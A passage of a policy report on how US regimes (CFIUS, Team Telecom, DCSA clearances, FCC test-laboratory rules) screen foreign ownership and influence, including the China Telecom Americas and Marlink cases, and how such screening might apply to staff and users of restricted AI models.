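Other rules may exclude too many investors. One would make an investor ineligible if it knowingly used any equipment from a company on certain blacklists. Read literally, this rule could disqualify a Japanese bank because of one Huawei router in a branch office. Because the rule covers only equipment that investors know about, it also gives them a reason not to look closely at what they own.

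The best argument for the program is that officials will have more time for investors like the one behind the Delaware fund if they don't have to investigate the same safe investor, such as a Canadian pension fund, four times a year. CFIUS says the program will not change its authority or the legal process, so a known investor could still fail a review.

This also limits how much time it can save. Knowing the investor in advance helps officials judge the threat, but they still have to study the particular business to judge the vulnerability and the consequences. Some investors told the Treasury that the extra paperwork might not be worth the benefit, and asked for lower fees or a presumption that their deals carry less risk. Pillsbury expects frequent filers from countries that CFIUS already considers low-risk to benefit most. A foreign company making its first American investment would not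 benefit, even if it posed no risk.

Others want the program to be tougher. *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews* (Swift and Soh, 2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, focuses on transparency and eligibility. Some commenters asked the Treasury to verify investors' answers in detail and map their networks of business partners. That would make the program more reliable but use up some of the staff time it is supposed to save.

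The Treasury has not decided how often investors must update their answers. If updates were annual, a fund could certify its owners in January, sell a 20 percent stake to a new partner in February, and file a deal in March with a questionnaire that was accurate when signed but is now out of date. CFIUS would have to ask again about anything that could have changed, which includes most of what it wants to know about an investor.

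## Team Telecom: ownership disclosure and the China Telecom Americas case

Team Telecom, the committee that advises the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), reviews licenses and can recommend that the FCC withdraw one it granted long ago, even if the carrier's owners haven't changed since. CFIUS, by contrast, reviews deals and rarely revisits one it has cleared. In 2021, on the advice of Team Telecom's member agencies, the FCC withdrew the operating authority of China Telecom Americas, the US subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned company.

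### How the committee works

A carrier needs a section 214 authorization from the FCC to carry calls or data between the United States and other countries. The FCC grants one if it decides that doing so serves the public interest. According to Chan's *CFIUS, Team Telecom and China* (2021), the FCC adopted a policy in 1997 of asking security agencies about any applicant when a foreign investor owns at least 10 percent of the applicant. The FCC also consults these agencies about undersea cables and about requests to exceed the legal limits on foreign ownership.

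Federal agencies assessed foreign participation in US telecommunications informally until April 4, 2020, when Executive Order 13913 set up a formal committee to do it. Almost everyone still calls the committee Team Telecom. The Attorney General chairs it, and the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security are the other permanent members. Its advisers include the Secretaries of State, the Treasury and Commerce. Advisers can object to a refusal, a revocation or unusual conditions, but only members vote.

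After the FCC refers an application, the committee sends the applicant questions. Once the answers are complete, the Director of National Intelligence has 30 days to assess the threat, and the committee has 120 days for its first review. The committee may find no current risk, or a risk that standard conditions can handle. Otherwise, it can take up to 90 more days for a second assessment. If it then wants to recommend refusal, the advisers have 21 days to object. To recommend conditions or a refusal, the committee needs credible evidence of a risk and a written analysis.

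The FCC makes the final decision, though it has deferred to the Team Telecom agencies on security for more than 20 years. A rejected applicant can challenge the FCC's decision in court. The White House list of trusted partners offers no comparable way to challenge a rejection.

### What an applicant must disclose

The FCC's rules first require applicants to identify their owners. Apax Partners and P8 Holding's *Application to Transfer Control of International Section 214 Authority* (2021), which concerned the satellite company Marlink, lists the name, address, citizenship and main business of everyone who would hold 10 percent or more, directly or through other companies.

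Applicants also answer standard questions, which the FCC adopted in 2021. The questions cover:

- the applicant's corporate structure, shareholders, directors and senior managers
- its relationships with foreign entities
- its finances and its record of obeying the law
- its services, network and main equipment
- where it will store US customer records
- who outside the country, and which foreign staff, can reach those records or the network

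The committee can then ask the applicant or anyone else for more information. If Larkfield had to answer questions like these, it would probably disclose its foreign bank loan and its state-owned customer, though CFIUS would normally have no reason to review either.

Several ownership thresholds apply, and they serve different purposes:

| Foreign stake | What follows |
|---|---|
| More than 5 percent | The holder usually needs specific approval if the company asks to exceed one of the limits below |
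| 10 percent or more | An applicant for international authority must name the holder, as it must name an American one |
| More than 20 percent in total, held directly | A broadcaster, common carrier or aeronautical radio licensee needs the FCC's approval |
| More than 25 percent in total, held through the controlling US parent | The licensee needs the FCC's approval |

The Communications Act sets the 20 and 25 percent limits (Mayer Brown, 2026). The 5 percent threshold comes from the FCC's own rules, which exempt some investors from it.

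### The ownership arithmetic

Suppose a foreign fund owns 20 percent of a holding company that has 40 percent of the votes in a carrier. Multiplying the two gives the fund 8 percent of the carrier, so the carrier would not have to name the fund.

Now suppose the fund's 20 percent stake comes with the right to appoint most of the holding company's directors. Multiplying the stakes would badly understate the fund's power, because the fund can decide how the holding company casts all its votes. The FCC counts any stake in the chain as 100 percent if it is at least 50 percent or gives actual control. The fund therefore counts as holding 40 percent of the carrier (100 percent of 40 percent), and the carrier must name the fund.

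The exception for votes appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), and the 2021 edition of the FCC's rules for carriers has the same exception for ownership in general. But when the FCC applies the limits on foreign ownership, it counts equity separately from votes. Under the FCC's *How to calculate indirect equity and voting interests* (2020), equity is always multiplied, whoever has control. Assuming the holding company also has 40 percent of the carrier's equity, the results are:

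| What the FCC is calculating | Fund does not control the holding company | Fund controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership, in a carrier's application | 8 percent | 40 percent |
| Votes, for the foreign-ownership limits | 8 percent | 40 percent |
| Equity, for the foreign-ownership limits | 8 percent | 8 percent |

The FCC's 2026 reforms also define the "controlling US parent", the company where the calculation for the 25 percent limit starts, according to the Federal Register (2026).

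Rules like this produce odd results near the cutoffs. In the Marlink deal, two Cayman Islands funds owned almost equal shares of a company that was to hold 51.8 percent of the buyer. The fund with slightly more than half of that company counted as owning all 51.8 percent, while the other counted as owning 25.5 percent.

At the top of the same structure, six people equally shared control of 60.2 percent of the votes. Each had 10.03 percent, just enough that the application had to name them. With a seventh equal partner, each would have had 8.6 percent, and under the multiplication rule alone, the application would not have had to name any of them.

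### China Telecom Americas, from approval to revocation

The FCC first authorized the Chinese parent company to carry international traffic in July 2001. Its American subsidiary took over that authorization in 2002 and received a second one the same year. The subsidiary, a Delaware corporation, leased lines from other carriers, provided private circuits for businesses and sold mobile service over other companies' networks.

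In 2007, during a corporate reorganization, the subsidiary sent a letter of assurances to the Justice Department, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. It made five commitments, according to the FCC's *Order on Revocation and Termination* (2021):

1. It would make US customer records available in the United States in response to lawful requests.
2. It would take "all practicable measures" to prevent unauthorized access to records and communications.
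3. It would not give them to a foreign government unless US law allowed it and the three agencies or a US court had approved.
4. It would keep a contact in the United States to handle wiretap orders and subpoenas.
5. It would tell the agencies if important facts in the letter changed, or if it did anything that required notice or an application to the FCC.

The FCC made these promises a condition of both international authorizations.

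On April 9, 2020, five days after President Trump signed the executive order, the agencies recommended that the FCC revoke the authorizations. The company responded with a 72-page brief and 15 exhibits, and later filed another 62 pages. In October 2021, about a year and a half after the recommendation, the FCC voted to revoke the authorizations and gave the company 60 days from the order's release to end the services.

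Edwards (2022), in *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*, upheld the decision for the federal appeals court in Washington in December 2022.

### What the revocation rested on

The FCC's main findings had different grounds:

| Ground | Finding | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| State ownership | The Chinese government could control the company | The chain of shareholdings, shared executives among the parent companies, and the Communist Party's formal role in the direct parent |
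| Future compulsion | The company was "highly likely" to have to comply with Chinese government requests | Chinese cybersecurity and intelligence laws from 2017 and 2018 |
| Breached commitments | The company had broken the second and fifth promises in its letter | Records that staff abroad could open, and two FCC applications it had not reported to the agencies |

The FCC also found that the company had not been candid with the government, and that further conditions would not solve the problem.

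The evidence of Chinese government ownership was strong. A Hong Kong-listed company owned all of China Telecom Americas. A Chinese state-owned company held about 71 percent of the listed company, and a government body owned all of the state-owned company. When the FCC calculates voting interests, it counts that 71 percent as 100 percent.

China Telecom Americas argued that its local managers ran its day-to-day operations. The FCC replied that the parent chose the directors and approved major decisions, which was enough to show control. The company also compared the parent's approval rights to normal investor protections, but the precedent it quoted concerned minority shareholders, and this parent owned every share. The company's incorporation in Delaware did not change the outcome. Millrace, the Ohio security firm with a foreign parent, could make the same three arguments, but they would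 probably fail too.

The parent had also changed its articles of association in January 2018 to require its board to consult Communist Party organizations within the company before deciding important matters. A share register doesn't show this kind of control.

The finding about future compulsion relied on Chinese law as well as ownership. The 2017 cybersecurity law requires Chinese companies to cooperate with government supervision, and a 2018 regulation allows police to inspect them in person or remotely. The FCC also had to show that the company could do harm if Beijing asked it to, since pressure from Beijing would matter less if the company had no access to communications. China Telecom Americas could use its equipment and services to monitor unencrypted traffic and redirect US communications through China.

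China Telecom Americas called this "mere speculation." The court held that the FCC did not have to wait for a risk to materialize. It pointed to recent Chinese espionage, including several US indictments in 2018, but described no case of China Telecom Americas itself intercepting or misusing American communications.

That is a weakness in the public evidence, perhaps an unavoidable one, because successful interception may leave no trace that the government can publish. For the same reason, it is almost impossible for an honest company to clear itself. China Telecom Americas seemed to concede in court that nothing it did could resolve concerns based on changes in US policy toward China.

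China Telecom Americas breached specific terms of its letter to the government. It had stored some US records abroad at times in 2013 and 2014, and did not tell the government until 2016. In March 2021, staff in China and elsewhere could still open US records through a shared database. The company had also failed to report two FCC applications for signaling codes. It argued that the letter required it to report only important applications, but the court rejected that reading.

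The court held that the security risk and the breaches each justified revocation on their own. But a company with a different owner probably would not have lost its license for the breaches alone. T-Mobile, which a German company controls, failed to protect sensitive data and paid $60 million. Marlink broke commitments in its letter to Team Telecom and paid $175,000. Both kept operating. China Telecom Americas was probably treated more harshly because Beijing owned it and could compel it.

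### What the company was entitled to

China Telecom Americas wanted access to the government's evidence, a live hearing before a neutral judge and a chance to correct its breaches. It got two rounds of written argument and a period for public comments. The court found this sufficient, largely because the company did not dispute the main facts, including who owned it and where its database could be accessed, so a hearing with witnesses would have added little.

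The government also had classified evidence from foreign-intelligence surveillance. The FCC said the public record was enough without it, and the court based its ruling only on that record. The company never saw the classified file, but the judges read it privately to check whether it contained anything that might help the company, and concluded that it did not.

### Letters of assurance and the Marlink case

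A letter of assurance, called a letter of agreement in recent cases, contains commitments that the applicant negotiates with the committee. The committee then tells the FCC that it has no objection as long as keeping those commitments is a condition of the license, and the FCC can write that condition into the grant. If the company breaks a commitment, the FCC can fine it or end the authorization.

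Marlink, based in Houston, provides satellite communications for ships and remote sites. In September 2021 the French firm Apax agreed to sell control of Marlink to P8, a Luxembourg company controlled by Providence, a private equity firm in Rhode Island. Five of the six people at the top were US citizens, and the sixth was French. Apax funds would keep 37.4 percent of P8. The sale therefore moved control of Marlink from French managers to mostly American ones, but Team Telecom still reviewed it and required a letter.

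Linklaters (2026), a law firm, thinks the explanation may be P8 itself or other foreign investors in its funds. The firm reasons that only Marlink and P8 signed the letter, so Apax probably wasn't the main concern. It warns that investors who use foreign funds may face a Team Telecom review even when CFIUS has no role.

This is a reasonable guess, but the government has not confirmed it. Another possible reason appears in the letter, where one of the central requirements concerned foreign employees who could reach US records or infrastructure. Marlink's parent has its headquarters in Norway, and those employees would have raised the same concern even if the buyer had been entirely American. Either way, American control at the top did not resolve the government's concerns, and the FCC had good reason to look below the controlling owner.

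Marlink had to notify the Justice Department at least 30 days before giving any foreign employee access. In May 2024 it sent a notice about several employees, and the department found that some of them apparently already had access. The FCC's *Consent Decree* reports that 303 foreign employees had access by the time of its investigation, and that Marlink had not submitted 186 of them for vetting. The company had relied on an inadequate manual screening process.

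The Justice Department later approved all 186, so the failure seems to have done no harm. But for a long time neither Marlink nor the government could have known that.

Marlink agreed to the payment and a plan to improve its controls. The FCC (2026) described the January settlement as the first time it had enforced a Team Telecom agreement. The payment came to about $940 for each unvetted employee, which would not deter a large company. The settlement did establish that the FCC will act.

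The executive order requires the committee to monitor these agreements without unduly straining its resources. Marlink's problem surfaced because the company itself sent a notice two years after signing. A company that sent no notices might have gone undetected for longer.

### Reopening old licenses

Under the executive order, the committee can vote to review any existing license that the agencies have already examined, and can then recommend new conditions or revocation. The order sets no age limit for the license and no deadline for the review, and it does not offer the safe harbor that CFIUS gives to deals it has cleared.

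There is a strong case for the power to reopen an approval. One of the authorizations that China Telecom Americas lost dated from 2001, when American security agencies worried more about terrorism than about Chinese hacking. The Chinese laws that later influenced the decision to revoke it did not exist yet. Without this power, the FCC would have had to rely on a judgment about a very different situation.

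The power is also unsettling for a company that has done nothing wrong. Suppose a carrier spends $200 million on equipment after the committee clears it. Eight years later, its owner's home country passes a law that lets police inspect telecommunications companies remotely. The carrier could lose its authorization even if it opposed the law and kept every promise. The FCC would have to give it notice and a chance to respond, but the China Telecom ruling suggests a court would defer heavily to the agencies on whether the new risk was acceptable.

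### The rules on foreign-adversary ownership

In 2025 the FCC began to look more systematically at ownership by countries the US government calls foreign adversaries, including China and Russia. It restricted foreign-controlled test laboratories and proposed a much broader disclosure rule, which it adopted in January 2026 in *Protecting Our Communications Networks by Promoting Transparency Regarding Foreign Adversary Control*.

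Virtually every company with an FCC license or authorization must determine whether it is under foreign-adversary control, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Establishes Broadly Applicable Ownership Reporting and Information Collection Regime* (2026). Such control includes any case where a foreign adversary owns a company, controls it, or has it under its jurisdiction or direction, according to Nguyen and Paranzino's *FCC Foreign Adversary Control Order Takes Effect June 9* (2026). A 10 percent stake, in votes or equity, is enough to count as ownership.

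The FCC's rule is much broader than the CFIUS control test. An investor with 10 percent of the shares and no board seat can bring a company under the rule. The words "jurisdiction or direction" also cover some of the risk of compulsion that mattered in the China Telecom case, since a company can be subject to a government's orders even if that government owns none of it.

CAICT's *United States* (2026), a summary from a Chinese research institute, describes how the FCC sorts license holders into three schedules by risk. Companies under foreign-adversary control must also disclose anyone who holds 5 percent or more. If the summary is right, a company whose only link to an adversary was one investor with a 6 percent stake would not have to name that investor under this rule, because the stake would be too small to count as control.

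The FCC announced in January that it plans to publish a list of the companies under foreign adversary control (FCC (2026)). The reporting rule took effect on June 9, but Mondaq's *FCC Finalizes Broad Foreign Adversary Control Reporting Rules for FCC Regulatees* (2026) notes that companies do not have to file until the FCC announces a compliance date and opens an online portal. The rule mainly collects information and does not automatically revoke the licenses of listed companies.

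### Delay and uncertainty

Carriers have complained about Team Telecom's slowness for years. China Mobile, another Chinese state-owned carrier, applied for an authorization in September 2011, and the agencies did not recommend refusing it until July 2018, according to the record cited in a later case (D.C. Circuit, 2023). The FCC refused the application in May 2019 (Collins, 2024, in *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC*). The law firm Locke Lord (2020) noted that the informal group had no official rules or timelines, and that critics thought it took far too long.

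The executive order addressed part of this complaint by setting limits of 120 and 90 days. But Bressie (2020), a telecommunications lawyer, saw "significant loopholes" in the deadlines and a greater risk that the government would revoke licenses retroactively. Bressie represents companies that go through these reviews, and was later one of the lawyers for Apax and Marlink, but the objection about deadlines is sound. The clock starts only when the Attorney General decides that the applicant's answers are complete, so a short-staffed committee could gain a month by sending another round of questions.

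In the Marlink sale, for example, the companies applied on September 13, 2021, asked for streamlined processing and hoped to close by the end of the year. The FCC approved the transfer of the international authorization 253 days later, on May 24, 2022. That is longer than the two review periods combined, so the 120 days probably did not start when the companies applied. The deal closed on July 1, according to Providence Equity Partners (2022). It also needed approvals in other countries, which may account for some of the delay.

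In reply, the agencies mostly defend the need for reviews. The Justice Department says that the United States remains open to investment, but that its prosperity depends on managing security risks effectively and that rivals must not be able to turn American networks into a vulnerability. Few critics would dispute that, but it doesn't explain why a review that ends in approval should take eight months.

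In January 2026 the FCC also clarified its procedures for companies that ask to exceed the foreign-ownership limits, partly to get "shorter processing times", according to Wiley Rein's *FCC Reforms Foreign Ownership Rules and Filing Processes* (2026). Clearer definitions should mean fewer calculation errors in applications and fewer rounds of questions. They will help less if the delay comes from the security agencies, which still decide when their own review period starts.

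Filing reform cannot remove the uncertainty about existing licenses, because the government has to be free to respond to new threats. The government could reduce that uncertainty by telling license holders which changes would prompt a review, such as a new owner or a new law in the owner's country. Companies could then plan for some of these changes. But a company could still lose its license even if it kept all its promises, since the court held that the security risk alone was enough to justify revoking China Telecom's.

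## Classified contractors and equipment test laboratories

CFIUS reviews only investments and Team Telecom only licenses, but two other US systems screen organizations because of what they will handle or test. The Defense Department checks for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) in contractors that need classified information. The FCC checks who owns the laboratories that test electronics before they go on sale.

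### What a contractor must disclose

Suppose the Navy wants Larkfield to write software for the pumps at a submarine base, using classified plans. Larkfield would need a facility clearance, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) would look into its foreign ties. Larkfield would start by filling in a standard form, SF 328. Suppose it has the foreign fund as an investor as well as the foreign lender and customer:

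| Subject | What the form has long covered | What Larkfield would report |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Foreign holders of 5 percent or more of the voting shares | The fund's 40 percent, if Larkfield knows who is behind it |
| Directors | Directors or senior managers who are not US citizens or who work for foreign organizations, and any foreign power to choose directors | The fund's right to fill three of five seats |
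| Debt | Any debt to a foreign person | Its largest loan |
| Income | 5 percent or more of revenue from one foreign source, or 30 percent from all of them | The state-owned water company that provides a third of its sales |

DCSA considers all four, including the loan and the customer that CFIUS would normally leave alone, and it expects contractors to report changes. If Larkfield got its clearance in October and sold 40 percent of its shares in December, it would have to report the sale. A contractor must also report signing a major foreign contract that would bring in substantial revenue, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024).

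Larkfield's founders may never have heard of the investor behind the Luxembourg company, but DCSA is a counterintelligence agency and can investigate further.

### What each remedy takes from the owner

DCSA can often clear a company with foreign ties if the company accepts restrictions. The restrictions depend mainly on how much power the foreign owner has:

| Remedy | Usual situation | What the foreign owner loses | What it keeps |
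|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | A minority stake with no power to choose a director | Access to classified information | Its votes and profits |
| Security control agreement | A minority stake with a right to a board seat | The same access, and some weight on the board, because approved outsiders join it | A voice through its own director |
| Special security agreement | A majority stake or effective control | The same access, and the power to outvote the approved outsiders | A smaller voice on the board, and its profits |
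| Proxy agreement | A majority stake or effective control | Nearly all its voting power, which approved US citizens exercise | Legal title, profits and a say in a few major decisions, such as selling the company |
| Voting trust | A majority stake or effective control | Nearly all its voting power and legal title to the shares | Profits and a say in the same few decisions |

DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* gives the example of a British citizen who owns 10 percent of a company's voting stock but can't appoint a director. A resolution is enough in that case, because the directors only have to promise to keep one shareholder away from classified material. A minority investor with a veto over board decisions may need a stronger remedy, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation Commercial Space Era*.

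Under a security control agreement, the foreign owner keeps a voice in the company through what the Department of Energy calls an inside director. Outside directors balance that voice. They must be US citizens with no earlier connection to the company or its foreign owner, according to *How FOCI Boards Work*, a guide from the compliance firm ISI Defense. The company must also have a permanent government security committee.

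Outside directors owe the company the same duties as any other director, but they must also shield it from its foreign owner, and these duties can conflict. If the owner offered to move Larkfield onto the owner's email system, saving $200,000 a year, the outside directors might have to refuse even though the offer was good for business.

A special security agreement goes further by requiring outside directors to outnumber inside ones, according to slides from NDIA, a defense industry association. The fund might keep one seat on Larkfield's board, with the founders holding two and outsiders the other two. Older guidance in the U.S. Army's *FOCI Mitigation Instruments* limits the information that a company can receive under a special security agreement, but not under a security control agreement. According to the NDIA slides, officials must also make a "National Interest Determination", a finding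 that giving such a company the most sensitive material serves the national interest.

A proxy agreement or voting trust normally avoids that limit because the foreign owner gives up most of its rights to US citizens whom the government has approved and cleared. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) calls these "negation" agreements and reserves "mitigation" for the milder remedies. A foreign parent can therefore keep some influence over its subsidiary, or give up nearly all of it so that the subsidiary can see more.

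Millrace, the security firm wholly owned by a foreign parent, would need one of the three strongest remedies. Under a proxy agreement, approved Americans would choose its managers, and the parent would get little more than the profits. If the parent phoned an engineer to ask for a client's list of flaws, the engineer would have clear orders to refuse and report the call. The agreement would address the risk of pressure from a foreign owner, which OpenAI's identity checks miss. But a firm of eleven people might not be able to afford the outside directors.

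The remedies work less well against influence. Holland & Knight suggests that a board resolution, or the stricter special board resolution, may suit a company with foreign debt. ISI Defense's *Special Board Resolutions and QMPs* calls the special resolution DCSA's most common remedy. At Larkfield, a special resolution could keep the foreign bank away from the Navy's plans, but the bank would have leverage until somebody repaid the loan.

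### Why the FCC screens laboratories

Phones, routers and other devices that emit radio waves need FCC authorization before anyone can sell them in the United States. For most new wireless devices, a test laboratory measures the device and writes a report, which a private certification body reviews before deciding whether to approve the device. Accreditation bodies check that the laboratories are competent.

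Equipment test laboratories see products "often months before" they reach the market, as FCC Chair Brendan Carr put it, and they vouch for those products. The Justice Department warned the FCC that a foreign government could exploit either role. Such a government could use a laboratory to collect designs from many companies, or have the laboratory overlook a weakness that spies could use later. AI evaluators are in much the same position because they see models before release and vouch for them.

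A Chinese industry group, TAF, objected that laboratories don't modify the products they test and that the system had worked without security incidents. The objection about modification is weak, because a laboratory can do harm just by passing a device it should fail. The objection about incidents is stronger, and the FCC did not answer it with an example. It called its rules "proactive measures against evolving risks." As in the China Telecom case, the government acted on what a foreign state could do, without showing publicly that the state had done it.

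TAF also argued that accreditation under international technical standards should be enough. The FCC replied that those standards are a minimum requirement, because a competent laboratory can still take orders from a hostile government.

### The 2025 rule

The FCC adopted its ownership rule in May 2025, and the ban took effect that September. FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2025) defines "prohibited entities" to include the governments of foreign adversary countries and companies on seven US lists. A laboratory fails if a prohibited entity does any of the following:

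- holds 10 percent or more of its equity or votes, directly or indirectly
- has the power to decide its important matters, "whether or not exercised"
- directs its activities, or pays for most of them

The wording about important matters closely follows the CFIUS control test, but the 10 percent limit is stricter. A laboratory is excluded if a prohibited entity holds a 13 percent stake in it, even if that stake would not amount to control under the CFIUS rules.

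The ban also covers certification and accreditation bodies, since a hostile owner could otherwise buy the organization that checks the laboratories. It extends to a simpler procedure in which manufacturers declare that their own devices comply.

Laboratories must certify that no prohibited entity owns or directs them, and name everyone, American or foreign, who holds 5 percent or more. They have 30 days to report changes. Communications Daily's *Costs of Bad Labs Rules Should Be Minimal FCC Says* (2025) reports that the FCC expected each of 706 organizations to need about two hours of legal work at $300 an hour and eight hours of staff work at $57 an hour. That comes to $1,056 each, or about $746,000 a year in total.

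The 30-day deadline was a problem for companies listed on a stock exchange, which may not know right away that someone has bought 5 percent of their shares. Garmin, which makes navigation devices, pointed this out, and the FCC agreed that for US listed companies the 30 days should start when the company learns of the change.

As of May 2026, the certification and 5 percent disclosure requirements had not yet taken effect, because new federal paperwork needs separate clearance. The FCC had been enforcing the ban through its own research. This works when the owner is a state company that describes itself on its website, but would work much less well if a Luxembourg holding company concealed the owner.

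Some industry groups wanted a milder rule. TIC, a testing industry group, thought disclosure alone would be enough. The FCC answered that disclosure might not keep dangerous owners out, and that officials would have to review each laboratory's owners individually, leaving the industry unsure what they would decide. TIA, a telecommunications trade group, proposed initially barring only laboratories wholly owned by listed companies. The FCC pointed out that this would allow a laboratory that listed companies owned 99.99 percent of.

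The Heritage Foundation, a think tank, asked why a stake below 10 percent might be risky but one below 5 percent would not be. The FCC mostly answered that 5 percent balances security against paperwork. That is reasonable for a reporting threshold, but it doesn't show that a 4 percent stake is safe.

### The Ningbo laboratory

TÜV Rheinland/CCIC (Ningbo) was a joint venture in China whose tests contributed to hundreds of device approvals. CCIC, a Chinese state-owned company, provided 49 percent of its capital and appointed two of its five directors. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland indirectly controlled the rest.

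The FCC sent the laboratory a notice on September 8, 2025, and the laboratory replied that its German parent was in charge. The FCC opened a formal proceeding in October and invited another reply. The laboratory then asked for an exception where the Chinese shareholder "does not and cannot exercise any actual control." It also pointed to its clean record and asked the FCC to name any remaining security risks so it could address them.

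The FCC's *Order Withdrawing Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026) rejected these arguments on February 12, 157 days after the notice. The 49 percent stake was enough on its own, but the FCC also found that CCIC had real influence. The laboratory had said its directors needed to be unanimous only in exceptional cases, such as insolvency, but its articles of association also required unanimity to set up its internal management and define its managers' powers. CFIUS treats a veto over bankruptcy as an ordinary protection for a minority investor, but a veto over managers' powers is much closer to control.

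The FCC applied a fixed limit and didn't accuse the laboratory of falsifying a test. A fixed limit makes decisions quick and predictable, but this one left no room for a remedy like those DCSA uses. CCIC might have agreed to give up its directors and vetoes, but the laboratory would still have been in Ningbo, where Chinese authorities can give orders to its staff regardless of who owns it.

### From owners to whole countries

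In September 2025 the FCC named the first eleven laboratories it considered owned or controlled by a foreign adversary's government. They included UL-CCIC and the research institute CAICT. The FCC refused applications from four more laboratories that month, according to EMC Directory's *FCC Continues Deauthorization of Testing Laboratories Having Ties with Foreign Adversaries*. Urbach (2026) reports that four laboratories lost their recognition in February, including the Ningbo joint venture and the Chongqing Academy of Information and Communications.

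The FCC (2026) announced that it had acted against 23 laboratories by April 30, 2026. In an order adopted that day, it said it no longer recognizes 21. The larger number also includes refused applications, which may explain the difference.

The FCC (2026) also announced in June that it had begun proceedings against a laboratory that had apparently given false test results "willfully and repeatedly." An ownership check wouldn't have found this problem if the laboratory had acceptable owners.

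The FCC's April order, *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026), also began to address location by requiring laboratories to report how many employees do FCC testing and where they work, since that affects which governments can put pressure on them. It also sets up a confidential channel for reporting suspected violations. For some new technologies, it speeds up review of devices tested in the United States or in countries that accept American test results in return.

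On October 29 the FCC went much further and voted unanimously to exclude every laboratory in China, according to Neenan's *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment* (2026). The rule covers all countries that deny reciprocal treatment to American laboratories, The Express Tribune reports in *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026), and is due to take effect in December 2028. Manufacturers will need much of the time before then to find replacements, because laboratories in China tested 82 percent of devices in 2025 and American ones tested only about 4 percent.

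Looking beyond ownership makes sense for security, because a private laboratory in Shenzhen with no state shareholder could pass the 2025 rule and still have to obey Chinese security officials. But reciprocity, which also serves a trade aim, is a poor measure of that risk. If Beijing agreed to accept American test results, Chinese laboratories would pass the new test even though China's security laws had not changed, while a laboratory in a friendly country with no such agreement would fail.

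### Technology control plans

Checks on owners and countries don't settle which employees inside an approved company should have access. Companies that handle export-controlled technology manage this with a technology control plan, which is a set of written rules on which employees can access which technology and under what conditions. Such a plan can also be part of a FOCI remedy. *FOCI Action Plan*, an archived page from DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service, requires one when a cleared company has foreign directors.

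Companies need a technology control plan because the deemed-export rule treats showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. A company that makes chip equipment might let a Dutch engineer work on most of a machine but keep the drawings of one controlled part on a separate server and record who opens them.

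Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, written after the June order that barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, proposes that AI developers adopt such plans. They would have to change one part, because a model can produce controlled information that was never stored and so can't be locked up the way a drawing can. Developers should therefore log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses.

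The proposal also matches the checks on foreign employees to the harm they could do:

| Employee's access | Check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and government watch lists |
| Unreleased models, or tests of cyber and weapons skills | A review of "substantive contacts" with certain countries |
| Ability to move model weights or turn off safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, continuing checks, and a review of foreign influence and financial weakness |

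The idea of substantive contacts comes from US arms-export rules. It covers regular travel to the countries of concern, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, business or financial ties, and other signs that someone might pass technology on. Under those rules, nationality alone does not bar a person from access.

State law is one obstacle. Most leading developers are headquartered in California, where an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate an employee must disclose the inquiry, get written consent and let the employee request the report. Tom Lyons, of a group that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they shouldn't share a counterintelligence assessment with its subject. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum from early June, may offer a solution, since it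 allows agencies to help AI companies vet staff. The government could keep the sensitive information and give the developer only a recommendation.

This would solve the legal problem, but if officials confused a researcher with someone of the same name, the researcher might lose access to the most interesting work and never learn why. As with a refused partner, a reviewer with a security clearance could check the file.

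### Vetting people or excluding nationalities

Before June, administration officials had considered barring foreign employees of US developers from the most advanced models, The Information reported. The case for a ban is that vetting takes time and misses risky people with clean records, and that no questionnaire can reveal a threat a foreign government hasn't yet made against a researcher's relatives.

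Excluding everyone born or educated abroad would be very damaging. About 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to figures that Just Security cites. In a count based on leading AI conferences, 38 percent of researchers had earned their first degree in China, and 72 percent of them worked at American institutions. Many of those who lost their jobs would presumably work for competitors, including Chinese ones, and take what they know with them.

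Suppose a developer employs 600 foreign nationals and two of them secretly report to a foreign intelligence service. Banning foreign nationals would stop both, but the developer would lose 598 honest employees, and an American spying for money would remain. If only 30 people of any nationality could copy the weights, the developer could check those 30 very thoroughly. Some spies would still get through, but most of them would have much less to steal.

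Vetting can also become a ban on nationalities in practice. Most Chinese researchers abroad call their families and visit home, so they have regular travel to China and continuing contact with Chinese citizens. If reviewers refuse access for those reasons alone, they will exclude nearly everyone from China while claiming to judge individuals. To assess individuals, they would need to look at who the contacts are and what they could demand of the researcher, which is slower and requires information that developers don't have.

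For some tasks, export law leaves developers little choice but to exclude people by nationality. The Commerce Department requires a separate license application for each Chinese national who would see certain controlled technology, and the policy under the arms-export rules is to refuse licenses for Chinese nationals. Just Security accepts that developers may have to keep Chinese employees away from tests designed to make a model produce weapons information, but not from the models generally. This seems about right, because it limits exclusion by nationality to a few tasks where a single answer from the model could break the law.

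Larkfield's Canadian engineer, who has no ties to a hostile country, should easily pass such a review. The American engineer who is careless with passwords wouldn't face one, because these plans mainly cover foreign employees. Developers that adopt these plans should base the strictest checks on access alone, so that they cover everyone who can copy the weights, including Americans.

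## Which screening methods carry over to model access

The table covers three ways of deciding who may use a restricted model and three older US systems that screen organizations for foreign ties. The comparison between them is this report's own analysis. The table omits the Defense Department's checks on classified contractors, but their remedies come up later.

| | What triggers review | Who decides | What the organization discloses | Time | Conditions | Challenge to a refusal |
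|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI programs | An application | The developer, jointly with the government for Anthropic's top tier | Identity, registration, intended use, security controls | Anthropic's target is two days to two weeks below its top tier | Permitted uses, monitoring, limits on users | Some applicants can try again |
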